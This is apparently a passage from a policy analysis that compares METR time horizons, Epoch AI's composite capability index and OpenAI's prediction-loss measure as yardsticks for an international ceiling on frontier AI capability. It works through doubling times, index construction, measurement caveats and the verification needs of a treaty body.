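Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. A note on the method by METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

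horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then succeed 80% of the time on 3.2-hour tasks and about 12% of the time on 167-hour tasks, which Kwa and colleagues count as a month of work. A one-month ceiling on the 50% horizon would therefore permit models that sometimes complete month-long tasks. If even occasional success would be dangerous, the parties should set a much lower ceiling.

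The name "time horizon" causes some confusion. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a horizon isn't the time a model can work unattended, and that models usually finish tasks several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on each two-hour task. When METR examined tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

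### The record and the doubling time

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below come from that revision. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR researcher, gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6. The last row comes from METR's test of an early version of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
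|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Mythos Preview (early) | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

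In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so the January figures predate that correction.

Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, 95% interval 166 to 240). Recent growth has been roughly twice as fast. Using the new tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 (interval 107 to 161) and 89 days for those released since 2024. The change of tasks explains part of the faster growth, but even on the old tasks the doubling time was 109 days for models released since 2024.

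The latest figure is similar. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that METR's November update puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The rate in the table is slightly faster, with four doublings of about 100 days each between February 2025 (one hour) and March 2026 (16 hours). So a doubling time of about 105 days, half the original seven months, seems a fair summary of recent progress on this kind of task.

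### Whether the tasks can still measure the best models

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as ones it completes, because otherwise the curve could cross 50% almost anywhere beyond the longest task. By early 2026, it was running out of tasks that models failed. Understanding AI reports that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the set, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

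The long tasks were also the least well measured. Of the 31 that took eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the rest. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, follows METR's rule of leaving models with time horizons above 16 hours out of the fitted trend. A forecast of when models will reach a one-month ceiling would then exclude the models closest to it.

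In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that used much longer tasks. According to Faisal, it found that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR can therefore measure performance on longer tasks than it could in the spring, at least for work that a computer can check. But the update's full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and a one-month ceiling is still about four times as long as the tasks Astra can finish.

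### A ceiling of one working month

Suppose the parties agree that no model may have a 50% horizon above 167 hours. A model that starts at 16 hours has

log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

left before it reaches the ceiling. These take about a year at 105 days each and about two years at seven months each. The table adds the two ends of the interval for Mythos Preview and counts from March 2026.

| Starting horizon | Doublings left | Crossing date at 105 days per doubling | Crossing date at seven months per doubling |
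|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | Summer 2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | September 2026 | Early 2027 |

The possible dates span two years, and the earliest has already passed. METR's later result for Astra helps narrow the range. At 105 days per doubling, a 16-hour horizon in March would have grown to 40 hours, a full work week, by August, when OpenAI was testing Astra. The middle row at the faster rate therefore fits the new evidence well. If we count from November instead, a model with a 40-hour horizon has 2.1 doublings left, which would take about seven months.

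Forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast this measure would grow. In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half of the 24-hour forecast within weeks.

If tests take place every three months and it takes two more to test and stop development, the warning formula from the previous section gives

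167 ÷ 2^(152 ÷ 105) ≈ 61 hours

A model with a 40-hour time horizon would reach that warning level in about two months, so the parties would have to start preparing to enforce the ceiling almost as soon as they had signed it. Choosing an 80% success rate instead of 50% would give them about eight more months, because the model's 50% horizon would have to grow roughly five times longer, but it would also permit more capable models.

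### Whose working time counts

How long a task takes depends on who does it. When METR tried problems from its own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The models' results matched the contractors' times. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor 167 hours might take someone who knows the project between 9 and 33 hours. METR acknowledges this and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

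METR also calculates task lengths from successful human attempts only, and about half of the attempts on its longer tasks failed. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that taking the failures into account would raise models' horizons by 28–47%. If the testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the recent rate.

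The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of this analysis. Kwa and colleagues likewise have more confidence in the trend than in any single model's horizon, because a set of unusually easy tasks raises every model's result. This helps when comparing countries, since a shared error doesn't change whose model is ahead. It doesn't help much with a fixed ceiling, where the error can affect whether a model exceeds the limit. ErnestScribbler also notes that the trend itself could be wrong if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which METR's public data can't rule out.

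How hard the human testers try also affects the measured horizon. METR has acknowledged that its testers weren't especially well paid for speed or success, according to *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*. That post defines the horizon differently, as the task length at which the model's success curve crosses the human one. On that measure, Claude had basically caught up with METR's testers. If well-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon would fall to 36 minutes, but the expected date for matching humans would move only from early to late 2026.

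Even with perfect timings, a doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They used the models' results to estimate each task's difficulty for AI, then compared it with the time humans took. Among tasks that took humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

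Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and they found a fairly steady relationship between difficulty and human time above 30 minutes. They recommend publishing plots of difficulty against human time alongside the horizons, especially as benchmark developers add longer tasks. A treaty should require these plots too, since nobody yet knows whether there is another stretch between a week and a month where difficulty barely rises. If there is, models could cross most of the remaining distance very quickly.

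### Other kinds of work

A country could develop a model that is dangerous at something other than software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks, including ones for self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, although much of the data was less reliable. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

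Time horizons can differ a lot even within technical work. On another set of machine learning tasks, *WeirdML Time Horizons* puts Opus 4.6 at 38 hours (interval 22 to 62), about three times METR's estimate for the same model. The doubling time on those tasks was 4.8 months, so the two sets differ less in the pace of growth than in the level. A ceiling of "one month" would mean little unless the treaty named the set of tasks.

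METR's tasks are also unusually tidy. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that all the original tasks were automatically scorable, which is where reinforcement learning works best. Kwa and colleagues tried to allow for this by rating tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length but improved at a similar rate. However, a computer could score even the messier tasks, so results on them are weak evidence about work that needs a person's judgement.

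For the November update, METR tested some of that work. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers grade the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

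Studies of ordinary work support this caution. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee. In an analysis of benchmarks, Epoch AI found that progress had clearly accelerated since 2024, but perhaps not on tasks that are hard to verify.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives the largest reported gap, based on data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI in their jobs. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

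This comparison probably overstates the difference. Naam had to estimate METR-style horizons for the newest models from their scores on a composite index, and some tasks in company data may be impossible for anyone. If more than a fifth of tasks at every length are impossible, even a perfect model has no 80% horizon. But a 33-fold gap is too large to dismiss. It equals about five doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate.

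METR says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people and goals that a computer can't score. For a ceiling on automated AI research, the parties could use checkable tasks as an early warning and messier ones to decide whether a model has exceeded the ceiling. For cyberattacks, checkable tasks may be enough, because an attacker knows whether an attack has worked. A time horizon would be a poor measure for biological weapons, where the concern is how much a model helps a person.

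### What an international body would have to own

METR, the small non-profit that runs this measure, warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and about 1,000 runs, and METR's page listed several recent models, including GPT-5.5, without a horizon. A stocktake couldn't have gaps like that, so the parties would need to give an international body every model above an agreed level, including models that companies use internally and never release.

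The body would also need its own secret tasks. Testing a model on a company's computers can expose these tasks, because they have to be sent there. When METR tests open models, it uses only hosting services that agree to keep no data from its private tasks. Such a promise might not be enough between rival governments, so the body could run the models in its own secure facility or retire each task after a few uses.

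New tasks would need new human timings. If the body wanted 30 tasks of about a month each and had four people attempt each one, which is METR's usual number, the attempts would take about 20,000 hours, or ten working years. That is roughly eight times as long as all the human attempts in the original study. At an assumed $100 an hour, the work would cost $2 million, which is trivial for a group of governments. But many attempts would fail, and the body would also need tasks well over a month long to measure a model near the ceiling.

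Time is a bigger constraint than money. If it took a year to design the tasks and test people on them, horizons would grow elevenfold during that year at the recent rate. The body would have to start work on year-long tasks now to have them ready when models' horizons reached a month. It could save time by estimating some lengths, as METR does, but governments would then be arguing over an expert's guess. The people who set those lengths would need to come from several countries and work with the same tools and the same restrictions on using AI.

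A change of tasks could also put a model over the ceiling when the model itself hasn't changed. METR's January revision raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and cut one GPT-4 version's by more than half. An increase of the same proportion could move a model from 138 to 214 hours, past a 167-hour ceiling. Before retiring the old tasks, the body should therefore test several older models on both sets and adjust the ceiling.

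The testing body would need the right to publish its findings as well as access to the models. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR privileged access and let it share its main conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. In a stocktake, other governments would have no reason to accept a time horizon with that much evidence withheld. They would need at least the success rates by task length and the number of attempts, which the body could publish without revealing the tasks or how the company built its model.

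## Using composite capability indices as the yardstick

METR's time horizons come from one organisation's tasks, most of them in software. A composite index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Lifland and colleagues name it as a measure a government could use to track frontier models.

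### How the index is built

A plain average of benchmark scores would mislead, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have taken them all. When Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind the index, they had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible pairings were blank. They borrowed a technique from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

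expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope controls how quickly scores rise with ability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of ability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores, without using any information about a model's developer, release date or compute.

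### Three models and two benchmarks

Suppose three models have these scores:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not tested |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | Not tested | 73% |

Rearranging the formula gives

α(C − D) = ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

The right-hand side is 0 for a score of 50%, 2 for 88%, −1 for 27% and 1 for 73%. If we assume for now that both benchmarks have the same slope, the easy benchmark puts B's ability 2/α above A's. The hard benchmark's difficulty is 1/α above B's ability, and C's ability is another 1/α above that. C is therefore 4/α above A, although the two models never took the same test.

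These gaps don't yet have a size in points, because we haven't chosen a zero and a unit for the scale. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. If we set A at 130 and B at 150, then 2/α is 20 points, so α is 0.1. The hard benchmark then has a difficulty of 160, and C scores 170. Epoch AI fixes its scale the same way, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models, and zero has no special meaning.

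The slopes may well differ, and four scores aren't enough to estimate both. Suppose A takes the hard benchmark too. If it scores 4.7%, the hard benchmark's slope is 0.1 and C stays at 170. If it scores 0.7%, the slope is about 0.2 and C falls to 160. A difference of four percentage points in the weakest model's score therefore moves the strongest model by 10 points. Real fits have far more data for estimating the slopes, and Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

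### Recent scores and a rival ranking

In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. Hong reports that two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top places.

Epoch AI publishes 90% intervals with its scores. For four leading models from September 2024 to April 2025, the intervals are about 3 to 5 points wide. OpenAI's o3, for example, scores 147, with an interval of 145.3 to 148.5. If the intervals for Astra and Fable 5.1 are similar, a 2-point gap between their scores is too small to show which model is more capable. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so an interval 3 to 5 points wide covers roughly three or four months of progress.

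Epoch AI fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so those scores have no uncertainty intervals. Any error in the estimated gap between the two models stretches or shrinks the rest of the scale. If that gap were wrong by 10%, Astra's distance above GPT-5 would be off by 1.6 points, and the distance from GPT-5 to a limit of 205 points would be off by 5.5.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, instead averages results from nine evaluations to produce its Intelligence Index. The evaluations, listed in its *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, cover office work, banking tasks, coding and science questions, among other things, but none is devoted to mathematics. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5.1 leads with 66, and Astra and Sol are tied at 61. If a ceiling were set between the two best models, OpenAI's model would therefore exceed it on Epoch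 AI's scale, and Anthropic's would exceed it on the Intelligence Index.

The difference seems to come mostly from the mix of tests. Astra holds the record on Epoch AI's mathematics index, with 170, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Both organisations put Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra on software, by 167 to 164 on Epoch AI's software engineering index and by 70 to 67 on Artificial Analysis's coding index, although the two indices use different units.

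Negotiators would therefore argue about the list of benchmarks, and could also argue about how each one is divided. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight in the fit without adding any new data. The parties would need to agree on the weights as well as the list.

### A quarter of compute by 205 points

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, November 2026) proposes that AI companies promise to spend a quarter of their compute on safety once models reach 205 ECI points, and more as capabilities grow. The threshold triggers the spending, and a company that keeps the promise may continue past it.

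The 25% comes from nuclear power, where ptd finds that safety often accounts for at least 20–30% of a plant's capital costs. The 205 starts from a comparison of two disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and the damage from a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably the worst AI attack so far, at $3–6 billion. Astra was the strongest public model at the time, and ptd gives its score as 169. The last assumption is that danger doubles with every 5 points. With the midpoint of the Binance estimates, the figures fit together:

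log₂(700 ÷ 4.5) ≈ 7.3 doublings

7.3 × 5 ≈ 36 points, and 169 + 36 = 205

The score of 169 is 3 points higher than Lee's figure of 166 for Astra. Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds data, so both figures may have been correct on different days. Starting from 166 would lower the threshold to 202.

The figure of 5 points comes from Epoch AI's *FAQ*, where it describes a doubling of METR's time horizon, and only roughly and at the time the index was launched. ptd says it "used to" hold. The original paper supports it for that period. Ho and colleagues fitted

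time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

on their own scale, where one doubling takes ln 2 ÷ 3.69, or 0.19 units. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on that scale, and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and 1.97. Twenty ECI points are therefore worth 0.84 or 0.68 units, which makes a doubling 4.5 or 5.5 points.

Newer evidence suggests a range of about 4 to 5.5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon. If ECI scores rise 14 points a year and horizons double every 105 days, the recent rate for METR's measure, each doubling corresponds to 4 points. *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth in horizons at tenfold a year, which gives 4.2. Comparing single models gives a higher figure of 4.6 or 5.5, because between GPT-5 and Astra, horizons rose from 3.6 hours to very roughly 40, or 3.5 doublings, while the ECI score rose by 16 points on Lee's figure and 19 on ptd's.

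The 36-point gap would then represent 6.5 to 9 doublings. Starting from a 40-hour horizon, models would reach tasks that take a person about two to ten years, and nobody has tests that long. Ho and colleagues' formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of horizons, but the models had horizons of a few hours at most. Both measures also rely heavily on work that a computer can score, so they may rise together without showing much about performance on other work. About seven doublings is a reasonable central guess, but a treaty shouldn't depend on it.

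The inference from horizons to danger is much weaker. How much an attacker can steal depends on what the victim owns, how good the defences are and how many people are attacking, and none of these necessarily doubles when a model can do tasks twice as long. ptd calls the assumption "heavily simplified and inaccurate". Even if we accept it, small changes to the other inputs move the threshold.

| Change to the calculation | Threshold |
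|---|---|
| None | 205 |
| Binance loss of $3 billion | 208 |
| Binance loss of $6 billion | 203 |
| Astra at 166 | 202 |
| 4 points per doubling | 198 |
| Astra at 166, a $6 billion loss and 4 points per doubling | 193 |

The proposal's bigger problem is that it takes effect late. At 14 points a year, a model would go from 169 to 205 in about two and a half years, reaching 205 in spring 2029. ptd cites an estimate that AI able to outdo top human experts at almost all intellectual work would score 210, a level reached only four months later. Lifland and colleagues also give 25% as an example of a minimum share for safety work, but they would apply it much sooner and reserve another 70% for serving customers. ptd concedes that the demand looks like "a bad joke" beside such plans, but defends it as something companies might accept, which could set a precedent for stricter rules. That is a fair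 defence of making a commitment early, but it doesn't explain why the duty should start so late.

### What can move a score besides ability

A benchmark is a poor measure of models that answer nearly every question correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the ARC-AGI puzzles. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, an increase from 50% to 51% corresponds to a fifth of an ECI point, but one from 98% to 99% corresponds to more than 3 points. A few faulty questions could easily cause a change of that size, and an Epoch AI audit corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems (*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*).

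Epoch AI therefore has to keep finding harder benchmarks. Otherwise, the strongest models would no longer have four scores between 10% and 90% and would drop out of the index when a stocktake most needed them. But Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model has done well on them yet.

A benchmark score can depend more on the test set-up than on the model. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3 recorded 62.7% for an OpenAI model with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's system. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher figure. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, the difference would equal about 30 ECI points, or two years of progress. The other benchmarks would reduce the effect on the overall score, but the parties would still have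 to specify the software for every test.

Companies also choose which results to publish. OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of professional work. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results. A treaty body could go further and ignore company figures.

Developers can also train for public tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. In a stocktake, a country whose companies mostly publish open-weight models might then look closer to a ceiling than it is. Private benchmarks are the usual remedy, but new questions can also help. OpenAI worried that its models had already seen the old software flaws in ExploitBench, a hacking test, so it built a version from flaws dated June to August 2026. The body would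 have to replace such a test regularly, since the next model's training data might include the answers.

Refitting the index can also move an unchanged model across a limit, just as adding new tasks can when the limit is a time horizon. Suppose new data raised Astra's score from 166 to 169 and stretched the rest of the scale above GPT-5's score of 150 in proportion. A limit of 205 on the old scale would then be 150 + 55 × 19/16, or about 215, on the new one. If the parties left the limit at 205, they would have tightened it by 10 points, about nine months of progress, without deciding to.

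As with time horizons, retesting older models would help. The body could keep perhaps a dozen reference models and their test software unchanged, and run each model on every new benchmark. After each refit, it would convert the limit to keep it the same distance from those models. Epoch AI's two fixed models already serve part of this purpose, but Epoch AI says it may revisit them, and both are now well below the frontier. The parties would need to add stronger reference models as the frontier approached the limit, and companies would have to agree not to retire them. Epoch AI's code is public, so every government could at least repeat the calculation.

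### Whether the index tracks danger

The evidence connecting general scores to dangerous abilities is thin. Cybersecurity allows a rough check, because OpenAI ran Astra and Sol on two tests of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra is 4 points above Sol on the ECI. If the tests had slopes between 0.08 and 0.21, like Epoch AI's two examples, a gain of 4 points would have these effects:

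| Test | Sol | Expected for Astra | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 37–50% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 83–89% | 100% |

The general score predicted ExploitGym well and underestimated the gain on ExploitBench, though familiarity with old flaws may have inflated that gain. Two models from one company are too few to establish how well a general score predicts cyber capability. But the step from Sol to Astra also took OpenAI's models to the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it raised one index by only 4 points and the other not at all, so reviewers watching either index would have had little reason for alarm.

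A single score works best when a model's abilities rise together, as they mostly do. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' method explained 81% of the variation on average. But Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, probably because of what Anthropic chose to train them for. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field, so a virology model could stay well under a ceiling on general ability.

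A separate index for each danger would help. Epoch AI's Cyber ECI includes security benchmarks that the general index leaves out, and it can rate models that have no general score. Epoch AI also has versions for mathematics and software engineering. A treaty would need an index for biology too. The most informative biology tests take months in a laboratory, so that index would have to rely on written and computer-based tasks.

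The general index may be more useful for tracking the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in that pace and found that their method could usually detect it within two to three months. The method also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations where the pace hadn't changed. In the real data, they found a 1.95-fold speedup around April 2024, close to when METR's horizons also began to grow faster. Such an alarm would be a good reason to bring forward the tests for specific dangers, but false alarms are too common for the parties to treat it as proof that anyone had broken a pledge.

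## Using prediction loss as the yardstick

Composite indices need a steady supply of harder benchmarks, and they can rate a model only once it is finished. Prediction loss, or log-perplexity, needs only a text the model hasn't seen, and a developer can measure it during pretraining. OpenAI suggested prediction loss as the measure of progress in its call for limits on superintelligence. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, had made the case for it on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published OpenAI's scores.

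### From probabilities to a score

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. To score the model, a tester takes a real text and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose the text is "She put the kettle on to boil", each word is one token, and the tester scores the last four.

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
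|---|---|---|
| kettle | 5% | 3.00 |
| on | 80% | 0.22 |
| to | 50% | 0.69 |
| boil | 50% | 0.69 |

Log-perplexity is the average of the last column, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

The loss here is 1.15, which corresponds to a perplexity of e^1.15, or about 3.2. The model was therefore about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between three equally likely tokens each time. A model that predicted every token correctly and with certainty would have a loss of 0.

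Small differences in average loss add up over a long text. A model with a loss of 0.76 gives the right token only about 16% more probability than a model at 0.91, but it makes a passage of 100 tokens about three million times as likely. Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, because a program can use good predictions to store a text in less space. At a loss of 0.76, each token takes about 1.1 bits.

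### Between compute and capability

Training compute measures what a developer puts into a model, and capability tests measure what the finished model can do. Prediction loss measures what pretraining achieved. If two developers each use 10^25 FLOP, the one with better algorithms and cleaner data will get a lower loss. The parties therefore wouldn't have to tighten a limit on loss each year as pretraining becomes more efficient, or agree on an estimate of effective compute.

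This advantage looks larger since Anthropic revealed how little compute its models need. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and many took much less. Outsiders had estimated about 3 × 10^26 for a frontier run. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 in a single run. If so, a compute cap of 10^27 FLOP would barely restrict the best models, and many would fall below even California's 10^26 trigger.

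### OpenAI's figures

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main scores. In the table, the second column converts each one into the typical (geometric mean) probability for the right token.

| Log-perplexity | Probability for the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Models reached this level in 2026 |
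| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, not yet seen |

GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, is at 0.761, and an unreleased model from November is at 0.732. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) describes the text used for all these scores as OpenAI's internal code, which the company keeps out of training. The mathematics results therefore occurred at a certain level of skill in predicting code, and the score doesn't measure mathematical ability directly.

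Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Crossing a limit means going below it, since a lower loss is better. He doesn't propose a figure for any limit. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of where new abilities will appear, so a cautious limit would have to be above it.

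There may be little time to choose one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If GPT-5.2 was at about 0.90 in December 2025, the score fell by about 0.17 over the next 11 months. At that rate, an OpenAI model would reach 0.70 around January 2027. The fall could slow, but reviewers who extended the 2023 to 2025 trend would have expected almost no change in 2026. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce an avalanche of further pretraining advances as soon as 2027.

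### Caveats and reactions

Pachocki names four problems with using log-perplexity as a shared measure. Companies' scores are hard to compare, and a score doesn't correspond to any practical task. The measure also leaves out progress made after pretraining. For example, letting a model reason in writing before it answers can greatly improve the answer without lowering the model's log-perplexity. Finally, nobody knows the lowest score that any model could reach.

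The floor exists because some of what people write is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable. Suppose the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the error that a better model could still avoid. If the floor is 0.30, the same reduction removes 13%. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, reports Pachocki's warning that near the floor, even a tiny fall in loss could bring a large gain in intelligence. Equal reductions in loss may therefore not increase danger by equal amounts.

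The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responded, in a comment Mowshowitz reprints, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. This is a serious objection to treating 0.70, or any other figure, as the level where danger begins. Pachocki can say what models at 0.76 did only because OpenAI trained one and observed its behavior.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) aren't very worried by this, because they think AI progress should slow down now in any case. They consider a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train nothing with a lower loss than today's models for at least the next few months. Nobody would have to predict abilities, because the limit would be set at the current frontier. They think this freeze would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing progress.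 METR's Ajeya Cotra was more positive, calling perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible regimes.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, so a score on code could improve faster than prediction in general. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence against this. It measured the loss of open models on code, web pages and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training cutoffs, and the three results correlated strongly. This is reassuring about the measure, though it doesn't show how OpenAI's own models would do on other text.

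### Progress that the loss leaves out

Mowshowitz infers from the flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Kaplan makes the same point in a reply to Pachocki, using scores from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| OpenAI model | Prediction loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
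| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, whose capability score is 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have practically the same loss, but their capability scores rise from 130 to 140.5. Conversely, 机器之心 reports METR's finding that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since early 2026 than before, without a comparable acceleration in its ECI scores.

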